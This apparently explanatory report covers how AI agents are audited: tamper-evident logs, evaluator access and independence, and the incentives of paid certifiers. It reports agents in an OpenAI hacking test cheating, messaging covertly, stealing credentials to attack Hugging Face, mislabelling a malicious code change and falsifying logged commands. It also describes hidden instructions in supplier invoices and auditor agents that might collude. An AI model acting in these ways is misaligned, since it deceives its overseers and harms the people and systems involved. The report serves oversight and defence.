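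The administrator can recompute the chain too, so after changing record 3 they can replace every later hash and give the auditor a log with no inconsistencies. Somebody outside the company's control, a witness, therefore needs a copy of the latest hash. The witness needs only the 32-byte hash, not the invoices. If the company sends one every hour, the administrator can't change yesterday's payments without contradicting the hashes the witness holds, though they could still change a payment made since the last hash. A witness also prevents the company from showing the supplier one history and the auditor another, as long as both check with the same witness.

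The witness might be a timestamping service or a public log. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a public blockchain, which they think is justified mainly when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance whom to trust. On simulated workloads, their full system added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per action, and blockchain fees were $2.30 per 100,000 actions. If the purchasing agent handles 20,000 invoices a year and takes ten actions for each, the annual fees would be less than $5, so cost is not a good reason to leave a payment log unprotected.

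An auditor should be able to check one payment without the whole log, and a Merkle tree allows this. The software hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until only one hash, called the root, is left. Each round halves the number of hashes, so a million records take 20 rounds (2^20 is 1,048,576).

To prove that the payment is in the log, the company gives the auditor the record and one neighbouring hash from each round. The auditor hashes the record, joins the result to the first neighbour, hashes again, and repeats this with the other 19. If the final result equals the root that the witness holds, the record was in the log when the witness received the root. The proof consists of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and the auditor doesn't see the contents of any other record.

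Hash chains and Merkle trees are both established techniques. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces hash-chained timestamps to work by Haber and Stornetta that long predates AI agents built on language models. According to *Right to History* (2026), Merkle trees now protect billions of the certificates that browsers use to identify websites.

### What hardware attestation adds

A witness who receives hashes of the log can't tell whether a record was true when the provider made it. The provider could invent a clerk's approval, add it to the log and send the new hash on time. With hardware attestation, the agent runs in a protected part of a processor, and the processor computes and signs a hash of the agent's code and settings. The auditor compares this hash with the published hash of the approved version, and checks that only the approved code could have used the key that signed the log. A record that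 passes these checks came from the approved code, not from an employee who typed in a false entry.

As Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge, attestation proves only which code ran, not that it behaved correctly. If an attested agent pays a forged invoice, the log will accurately record a payment that should not have been made. The auditor also has to trust the processor's maker, because a flaw in the chip could let an attacker produce false proofs.

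### One purchasing agent, three audits

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their grades to a purchasing agent that matches invoices with orders and delivery receipts and reports any exceptions. They ask whether an audit would detect four faults. A supplier's note might contain a hidden instruction not to report an exception, a duplicate invoice might arrive with altered payment details, or an operator might later rewrite the log of exceptions. If the auditor is also an AI agent, the two agents might collude to suppress a finding.

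In arrangement A, the purchasing agent has no second agent to cooperate with, and it writes a monthly report on its own exceptions. The company learns of the hidden instruction or the duplicate only if the agent notices it, and the company would have no way to tell if an operator had rewritten the log.

In arrangement B, the company's internal audit team has a second agent repeat the matching from the provider's logs. This agent uses the same model family and connections to other systems as the first. It might catch the duplicate or the hidden instruction, but it would tend to make the same errors as the first agent, just as AI judges tend to make the same errors as each other. It would still not detect the rewritten log, and sharing a model would make it easier for the two agents to cooperate.

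In arrangement C, an outside firm repeats the matching with another company's model and a simple program that compares invoices, orders and receipts. The program catches the duplicate. The logs are witnessed and hardware-attested, so the firm can detect the rewriting. A hidden instruction is less likely to fool both models. The two agents also share no supplier or tools through which they could cooperate, though other hidden channels might remain.

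Ghanem and Al-Bander grade the evidence, who controls the auditor, and how few components the auditor shares with the agent, each from 0 to 3. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs to defeat only the weakest part. Arrangement A scores 0 on all three. B scores 1 for control, 0 for shared components and 1 for evidence, so its grade is 0 even though a real audit team did the work. C scores 2, 3 and 3, for a grade of 2, and only an auditor that somebody else appointed and paid could raise it to 3. A regulator's own auditor would get 0 if it relied on the agent's narrative.

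The lowest number is easy to understand but leaves out a lot. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, one grade 1 audit finds at least 51.6 percent of each kind of fault, while another finds no rewritten logs, so they want auditors to publish all three numbers.

The percentages are calculated from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not measured. For arrangement B, they assumed that 90 percent of the second agent's misses have the same cause as the first agent's, so the second agent catches 9.9 percent of the faults that the first one missed. They also assumed that an internal team reports 60 percent of what it catches, which reduces the figure to the 5.9 percent mentioned earlier for the hidden instruction and the duplicate. Other plausible values give anything from 2.0 to 15.7 percent. For arrangement C, the calculation gives at least 77.3 percent for every fault, but only 45.8 percent if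 the outside firm's model shares more of the agent's blind spots.

A more reliable result doesn't depend on those values. Even the best auditor can't find an alteration in a log that shows no trace of it. In the model, an auditor that is appointed by a regulator and uses a completely different AI system still detects no rewritten logs when it has only the provider's ordinary logs.

Hardware attestation doesn't help expose any of the four faults, because a signed and witnessed log already reveals the rewriting. It is worth adding when the provider itself might invent records. A certifier of ordinary purchasing agents could reasonably start by requiring grade 2.

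### A genuine log with a missing payment

These protections cover only records that exist. If the purchasing agent makes a payment that no software records, the hash chain stays intact and the witness's copy still matches the log.

Zhao compares two possible histories to prove that an auditor can't tell from a log alone whether it is complete. To apply this to payments, suppose that in one history an agent made two approved payments. In the other, it made the same two and a third that nobody approved, which it left out of the log. The logs are identical, so an auditor who reads only the log can't tell which history happened. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept this limit and say that completeness is not a goal of their recorder.

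*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the log that an agent's own software keeps about itself. According to Zhao, a hash chain over that log flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications that the researchers inserted, while comparing it with a second log, kept outside the software, flagged all 28. The comparison works because the software can't do much without calling its model, and a separate process records every request and reply. An entry found only in the outside log was omitted from the agent's log, and an entry found only in the agent's log was fabricated or rewritten.

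Numbering the entries also helps an auditor notice when one is missing. *HANSARD* (2026) describes a design in which separate recorders number everything that passes through five points, including model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. If the log skips from entry 411 to 413, the auditor can see that 412 is missing. But a payment made through a channel with no recorder never gets a number, so it leaves no gap for the auditor to find.

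An individual record can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that checked several thousand web addresses and hashed what it found. In 74 cases, its tool had stopped reading at exactly its size limit, so the hash was correct but might have covered only the beginning of the page. Similarly, a log that saved only the first two pages of a long invoice could miss a hidden instruction on page three. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to state whether the capture finished, what it was drawn from and what it excluded.

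The best check on the purchasing agent's log is the bank statement, because neither the developer nor the deployer writes it. Suppose the log for March lists 1,660 payments and the bank statement lists 1,661. The agent may have paid through a route that nobody logs, the log may have lost an entry, or an employee may have used the agent's credentials. Access records, which show who logged in and from where, can help identify the cause, but only if the deployer gave the agent credentials not shared with employees. The auditor should also check that every logged payment appears on the bank statement, because a missing one could mean a supplier wasn't paid.

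A bank statement can't show everything the agent did. Mail server records would show whether the agent emailed a supplier's bank details to a stranger, and which invoices arrived but were never dealt with. Network records would show connections to anything other than the mailbox, the ordering system and the bank, and access records would show who changed the payment limit and when. But the deployer's own staff usually run the systems that keep all three sets of records. An administrator who can edit the agent's log may also be able to edit these records, so they are weaker evidence than the bank statement unless a different team controls them.

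### What METR could learn about the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July shows how these problems arise in a large investigation. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Some agents looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software repository, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated.

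METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of investigation at OpenAI by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board (more than 70,000 messages and files) and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for any further data.

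These records showed that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The board started on the evening of 8 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and the attack grew rapidly on 11 July. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to look for clues at Hugging Face about how OpenAI would score their tasks. They expected a scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, but OpenAI wasn't running such a check.

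A list of tool calls would have shown the attack but probably not this motive. METR found the motive in the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another, and having both made the reasoning more useful than it would have been alone. The agents' descriptions of their own work were less reliable. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description.

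METR also tested whether its records were complete. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. METR concluded that it had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, but many of those transcripts had gaps, so it estimated that it held a bit over 90 percent of the activity itself. The investigators had begun with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI supplied a much larger set after METR pointed out the limits of its data, and METR then significantly revised its report.

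The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. METR doesn't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July. It thinks it unlikely that agents edited the message board, but it couldn't rule this out because agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. If an outside witness had held a hash of the board from 13 July, METR could have checked whether anybody changed those messages afterwards.

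More seriously, at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, had entries where the recorded command was not the one that ran. Agents had found a way to interfere with the software that carries out their commands. METR saw only small, obvious trials of this, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to find. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume in their table that a provider's log exposes an agent that misreports its actions. That is true only if the agent can't tamper with anything the log relies on.

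The amount of material was also a problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so METR had AI agents do most of the reading. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, which about 5 percent of the attackers also ran on. These agents made errors that METR didn't catch for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR found no case of them lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed one.

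Logs with fixed fields would reduce the need for this kind of reading. Bindschaedler and colleagues searched simulated incidents for the decisions of guardrails, the controls that allow or block an agent's actions. A query on the structured fields returned only relevant records, while just over 1 percent of plain text search results were relevant. A purchasing agent makes the same few tool calls thousands of times, so its log would suit fixed fields. An auditor could list every payment that lacks a matching order and would not need an AI to interpret the results.

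### Logging duties in the EU

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems classed as high-risk to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system once it is in use. Article 19 requires the developer to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for logs that the deployer controls.

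These duties don't apply yet because an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26, but it lets the European Commission limit some duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for AI in products whose own safety rules already give equal protection.

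Paying a company's invoices doesn't obviously belong to any of the high-risk fields, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the purchasing agent. Where they do apply, they require less than an auditor would want. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that Article 12 doesn't require logs to reveal tampering, and Zhao adds that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. More detailed standards are being prepared. According to Zhao, an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft in September 2026, and a European one was awaiting approval.

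Six months is also a short time to keep logs of payments. A company that examines its accounts once a year might discover in January that its agent made a duplicate payment the previous March. By then the developer could lawfully have deleted the log. A certification scheme for purchasing agents should require companies to keep payment records at least until the next annual audit ends.

### The cost of fuller logs

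Keeping more records for longer creates risks of its own, because a complete log is worth stealing. The purchasing agent's log would contain the bank details of self-employed suppliers, the names of clerks and whatever else people put in their emails. Competitors could learn from it what the company pays for its supplies. It would also contain the developer's instructions to the agent, which a fraudster could study to learn what the agent checks.

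Encryption can limit the exposure. Bindschaedler and colleagues' design puts only hashes and basic details, such as the time and tool name, in the hash chain. It stores the full content elsewhere and encrypts each record with a separate key. If an auditor needs three records out of a thousand, the company can hand over just those three keys. But the software derives the keys from a shared one, so a court or thief that obtained the shared key could read the whole batch.

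This design also makes it easier to delete personal data. The company could erase an old invoice and leave its hash in the chain, and the chain would still be consistent. But nobody could then check what the invoice contained, so the company has to choose between erasing data early and being able to answer a late complaint.

Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest applying the strongest protection only to records that an auditor's conclusions will rest on. For the purchasing agent, these would include payments, approvals and changes to the limit. The drawback is that somebody has to decide beforehand which records will matter. If the agent leaked a supplier's details by email and the company had protected only the payment records, the auditor would have no reliable record of the leak.

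### Claims that a log could support

No log can establish that "our agent is safe". Zhao calls a claim auditable only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The company should set these terms before the auditor looks at any records, so that nobody can redefine the claim to fit the results. A certificate for the purchasing agent could then make claims such as these.

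| Claim for March | Evidence | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent in use was the certified version | Identifiers of the model, tools and settings in every entry match the certificate | Whether that version behaves well |
| The log includes every payment the agent made | The log and the bank statement match in both directions | Payments from an account the auditor didn't know about |
| A clerk approved every payment above the limit | A separate system recorded each approval, with amount and account | Whether the clerk read the invoice |
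| Every payment had a matching order | The ordering system's own records | Whether the orders were genuine |
| Nobody changed the log after the hourly hash | The log agrees with the hashes that the witness holds | Whether the entries were true to begin with |

The auditor can find that the records support a claim, contradict it, or leave it undecided. One payment without an order contradicts the claim that every payment had one. Supporting that claim is harder, because the auditor needs evidence that no payment is missing from the log. If the ordering system lost its records for two days in March, the auditor should report the gap, call the claim undecided, and say which records would have settled it.

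A claim about every payment would also be just as false with one error in 1,660 payments as with 200. Buyers would learn more from a count, such as "3 of the 1,660 payments in March had no matching order". That count covers one deployer in one month, and would be a poor guide to April if the developer replaced the model on April 1. But certifiers that collected such counts from many deployers would begin to build the loss data they now lack.

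## What outside testers are allowed to see and publish

A certifier can compare the purchasing agent's log with the bank statement only if the deployer hands over both. Private testers have mostly had to negotiate for such evidence, for time to study it, and for the right to publish what they find. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for private verification of AI, points out in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that what testers get shapes their whole method.

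### Four levels of access

Most outside evaluators of leading models had no more access than ordinary users at the end of 2025, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*. A few had early versions of a model or could read internal documents. For the purchasing agent, each further level of access would let a tester answer questions that the previous level leaves open.

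| Access | What the tester can do | What it can find out | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Subscribe as a customer and send invoices | How often the agent pays forged invoices in the tester's own setup | Whether the model or a separate filter stopped the others |
| Extended interface | Compare several versions, read the model's written reasoning, switch filters off | What the model does when a filter fails | Whether the developer trained the model on the test invoices |
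| Model internals and training information | Study the computations inside the model, its training data and training logs | Whether the test invoices were in the training data | Whether staff knew about a fault and released the agent anyway |
| Staff and internal records | Interview engineers, read incident reports and release decisions | Whether the developer followed its own rules | What happens at a particular customer |

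OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models know about biology, an extended interface to assess two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5. OpenAI switched off its biological content filter for the test so that SecureBio could measure what the models knew, and not just how much of it the filter blocked. A certifier of purchasing agents should test with the filters both on and off, because customers get the agent with its filters on, but a fraudster will look for an invoice that gets past them.

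Testers with access to internal systems can also find faults that no customer could. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR reported a similar result in October, when one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's monitoring. Neither company sells these systems, so a tester with only the public product could not have reached them.

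### The model and the deployment

Even if a developer gives a certifier all its records, the certifier may not see how a particular customer uses the agent, because that customer, the deployer, holds the evidence. If the developer built the agent on another company's model, the certifier needs evidence from the developer, the deployer and the model's provider, and any of them can refuse.

Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if somebody has audited that model too. Their proposal covers only the companies that make the most advanced models. Kalkar and colleagues report that deployers rarely have the information they need from developers to evaluate an agent in their own setting. One audit of a model could serve the certifiers of every agent built on it, which would spare the model's maker dozens of separate requests.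 Each certifier would still have to examine the tools and permissions around the agent it certifies.

A tester with access to only one part may draw a conclusion about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen. An auditor might examine a company's best-known product and miss a riskier version made for one large customer. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination. An agent that only updates supplier records and another that only pays approved suppliers might each pass a test, but the first could add a fraudster to the records and the second could then pay him.

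### What the assurance levels promise

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. Higher levels give the auditor more access and time, and require less trust in the company. The paper's cost figures are its own loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What it shows about deliberate deception |
|---|---|---|---|
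| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | An extended interface, some internal documents, a few interviews | Almost nothing, because the auditor largely accepts what the company states |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | A partial view inside the models, incident and decision records, interviews across departments | It can expose cherry-picked results, but not a sophisticated or long-running fraud |
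| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, system and decision, with continuous monitoring | It should expose most concealment, unless the company has corrupted the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | It should expose even small hidden projects, though perhaps not an entirely new trick |

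Suppose the purchasing agent's developer knows that the agent sometimes pays twice after losing its connection to the bank, and hides the complaints. An AAL-1 auditor would find the fault only if it happened to test for it. An AAL-2 auditor would ask for incident records and might notice a gap, but would normally assume that the records it sampled were typical. An AAL-3 auditor could search the complaints system directly.

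The developer might also give the auditor a more careful version of the agent than the one it sells. Under AAL-2, the auditor checks for this by comparing statistical patterns in the outputs of the tested model and the model in use. For a buyer of purchasing agents, that check may be more useful than an inspection of the model's internals.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for developers of advanced models in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. The paper's contributors include employees of METR, Apollo Research, AIUC and UL Solutions, all of which could gain work from wider auditing. That doesn't make the ranking wrong, and auditors who see more will probably miss less. But the levels describe what goes into an audit, and what each level would catch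 is still a prediction. Researchers could test these predictions by hiding known faults in a company's records and counting how many the auditors found at each level.

Even AAL-1 would probably cost too much for a small company that sells a purchasing agent. The company's certifier can still adopt the practice of stating, beside each conclusion, what the auditor accepted without checking.

### AEF-1 and the four-day test

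The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for outside testers, has a standard called AEF-1. METR (2025), whose staff contributed to the standard, says it covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. According to NPR, it sets "minimum operating conditions" and includes questions about the conditions of a test and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. Several evaluators have adopted it voluntarily, and SecureBio has added further principles that it follows in every assessment.

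AEF-1 indicates that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days of access. SecureBio got four for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, according to SecureBio's disclosure. OpenAI had agreed to five, and SecureBio had already reduced the scope of its assessment. In April, SecureBio had access to the GPT-5.5 versions from the 2nd to the 9th. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that companies often give evaluators only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

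Extra computers can't fully make up for lost testing time. A laboratory can run thousands of simulated invoices in parallel, but a specialist trying to fool the agent has to read each answer before choosing the next attempt. A short test therefore tends to leave out the adaptive attacks a real fraudster would use.

The standard relies on evaluators to describe any ties that could affect their independence. METR, for example, has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies, and that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such employees.

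AEF-1 binds evaluators, not developers. SecureBio could publish that it had four days, but the standard gave it no way to get the other sixteen days. If the leading evaluators all refused to work under its minimum conditions, a developer that wanted an outside assessment would have to offer more time or go without. If only one evaluator refused, the developer would probably ask another.

### Review before publication

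Developers who give evaluators confidential information usually require the right to check the report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the contract counts test results as confidential, the company can block publication of unfavorable ones.

Such a review may do little damage if the evaluator can describe what it removed. Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in its report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some long extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato wrote that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions.

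METR used a similar method for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve the non-public evidence that METR would publish, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The public version opens with a statement that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing else important to the conclusions. Outsiders have to trust METR on this, but its reputation could suffer if a former employee of one of the companies later contradicted the statement.

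Contact with the company can also improve a review. When METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it also used evidence from an earlier review (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). For that earlier review, METR had read five passages missing from the public version of the report it was then examining and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. After METR reviewed the February section, Anthropic planned changes to it. METR (2026) published its original review alongside the updated one, with an appendix on the differences. A certifier could do the same when a developer corrects a fault in the purchasing agent, so that buyers see both the failed test and the retest.

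### The promise to embed evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI made a matching pledge on access, and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of the sources said Anthropic had softened its position with some evaluators by 8 October. Anthropic said this description didn't fit all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

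On 15 October Anthropic announced its terms with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the withheld text. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

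These are the best terms any outside tester is known to have obtained from a leading developer. They still exclude customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, so they fall short of AAL-3, under which an auditor can examine anything. The exclusion of customer data matters most for agents in use, because METR may learn a lot about how Anthropic trains a model without learning much about what a customer's purchasing agent does with it.

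Six people also can't read everything. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects such a team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the documents. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks, but Krell points out that those teams are bigger and have decades of practice. A small team can probably investigate one incident thoroughly, but it would need many more people to support a general statement that the company is safe.

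Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it requires approval only for new evaluators, while the two sides establish a working relationship, and may give SecureBio more freedom later. Until then, readers can't tell whether an approved report is favourable because the evidence was good or because Anthropic would have blocked an unfavourable one.

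Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Accenture also has a joint business group with Anthropic, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

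### OpenAI's narrower terms

OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes many of the terms.

- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
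- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of its findings.

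Mowshowitz welcomes the work but doesn't think it fulfils Altman's pledge. The four evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal chat, the company limits whom they can talk to, and none of them will check whether it keeps its own safety commitments. One advantage of the narrow scope is that readers can see whether Apollo confirmed each of the four specific claims it has to assess, such as that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

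Apollo's publication terms are stricter for interviews than for documents. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

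This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. It also lets the company withhold evidence that often exists only in conversation, such as an engineer's account of a skipped safety check. Employees may be reluctant to talk in any case. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, but either way, employees who have read about the case have a reason to say less to Apollo. METR has proposed private interviews with staff as a standard term for this kind of work.

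### Why developers limit access

Giving outsiders access to a model is a security risk for developers, because each additional person with access creates another opportunity for theft, and a stolen model could be used without any of its safeguards. Attackers also target evaluators. In 2026 they stole a METR key for access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts who knows what, which limits how much any one person could leak.

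Trade secrets are harder to separate from safety evidence, because the way a company trained a model may explain why it misbehaves. The companies worry that embedded staff could carry ideas to a rival. The talks in October covered having company employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Such a ban would make evaluators harder to find, since few people have the right expertise.

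Some findings are dangerous to publish. For example, the exact wording of an invoice that fooled the purchasing agent would help fraudsters. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators be open about the aims of a test and the kind of use it represents. According to UK AISI's summary, they would withhold details such as dangerous datasets and working jailbreaks. That reasoning would justify withholding the invoice's wording, but not the number of invoices that fooled the agent.

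### Ways to settle the conflict

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. This works well for documents but badly for interviews if a company employee is watching, and the auditor can't use its own tools on material that has to stay on site.

Confidential computing, which runs a model and a test together in a protected part of a processor, can sometimes replace a secure room. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a biosecurity test of this kind in which the secure computation took just over a minute, and quotes Google DeepMind researchers who write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". A developer that can't see the prompts can't train its model to answer them. The method suits a fixed test, such as a set of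 mock invoices, but would not help a tester who needs to question an engineer.

An auditor can give the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to a regulator, and publish a shorter version. For the purchasing agent, the public version could state the scope, the number of wrong payments and everything the certifier requested but didn't receive. The developer would also get the invoices that caused the failures. The public can't check the shorter version against the full report, so someone outside the company should have to compare them. At AAL-3, an oversight body would receive the unredacted report and could inspect the audit itself.

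METR can complain about a redaction, but nobody can overrule Anthropic. An arbitrator bound to secrecy could read the withheld passage and decide whether it contained a trade secret. Kalkar and colleagues say the bodies that could settle such disputes are still at an early stage. An arbitrator would also have to decide within days, since a ruling after the next model's release would be of little use to buyers. Public complaint costs less and is available now, but a company can ignore it if few people are paying attention.

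Kalkar and colleagues propose letting testers report a finding of "insufficient evidence". This needs no new institution, but its effect depends on the consequences of that finding. In a research report, a company may prefer "insufficient evidence" to a clear failure and withhold its logs for that reason. A certifier can remove this incentive by refusing the certificate in both cases.

### Whether certifiers get to see more

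Unlike a research group, a certifier can make access a standard condition of applying, because developers come to it for certification. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* describes an assessment based on clinical scenarios in which the applicant provides access to its system and may correct factual errors, but doesn't control the ratings or conclusions. The assessors fix their scoring criteria before they look at any output. A developer that applies for AIUC-1 also has to show the auditor production code, configuration and logs, which a research group could normally see only if the developer chose to share them.

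Certifiers see less of the underlying model. No certifier of purchasing agents is known to have anything like METR's access to Anthropic, and a company that only rents a model from Anthropic couldn't grant it. Government institutes have a level of access somewhere in between. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes voluntary agreements with the American and British institutes, and Brundage and colleagues list government institutes among the few testers that have seen models' reasoning and internal documents. Governments can also offer things a private laboratory can't, such as classified knowledge of how attackers work.

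How well a standard contract works depends on how willing the certifier is to turn applicants away, because a developer that won't show its complaint records can look for a certifier that doesn't ask for them.

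## What happens when the tested company pays the tester

A certifier loses one fee if it turns a developer away, but it may lose years of fees if it fails the developer's agent. Suppose a certifier tests the purchasing agent and finds that it sometimes pays forged invoices. The certifier can report this, or it can issue a false pass by leaving the failed runs out of its report and certifying the agent anyway. Four quantities determine how tempting the false pass is, and research on paid testers helps show how they work in practice.

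### When a false pass is profitable

Let V be the value of the future fees that the certifier expects from this developer, after costs. A bad report makes the developer more likely to leave, and Δ is the increase in that probability. Let q be the chance that somebody discovers the false pass, and L the certifier's loss if they do, including damages, penalties and the departure of other clients. On average, an honest report costs the certifier ΔV and a false pass costs it qL. The false pass is therefore the more profitable choice when

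ΔV > qL

Suppose the future fees are worth $500,000, a bad report adds 0.3 to the chance of losing the developer, and discovery of a false pass would cost the certifier $5 million. The expected cost of an honest bad report is then 0.3 × $500,000, or $150,000. If q, the chance of discovery, is 0.02, the expected cost of a false pass is $100,000, so lying leaves the certifier $50,000 better off on average. If q is 0.05, that cost rises to $250,000, and honesty is cheaper by $100,000. The break-even value of q is ΔV/L, which here is 0.03.

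These amounts are invented, and many testers would refuse to lie however much they stood to gain. But a strict certifier that keeps losing clients to lenient competitors will shrink while those competitors grow, so the market can become more lenient even if no tester ever does this calculation.

### How likely discovery is when failures are rare

To expose a false pass, somebody has to notice that the agent made a wrong payment, and somebody then has to establish that the certifier knew about the fault. For the first step, assume each customer processes 20,000 invoices a year and eventually notices half of its wrong payments. If the agent makes wrong payments at rate p over n invoices, the chance that somebody notices at least one is 1 − (1 − p/2)^n.

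| Agent's failure rate | Chance with one customer | Chance with 100 customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 63% |

With one customer and one failure in a million, q can't exceed 1 percent even if every noticed error is traced to the certifier. That is below the break-even value, so the certifier profits from the false pass. A certifier could easily know about such a rare fault. For instance, a specialist it hired might have found an invoice wording that fools the agent nearly every time but rarely appears.

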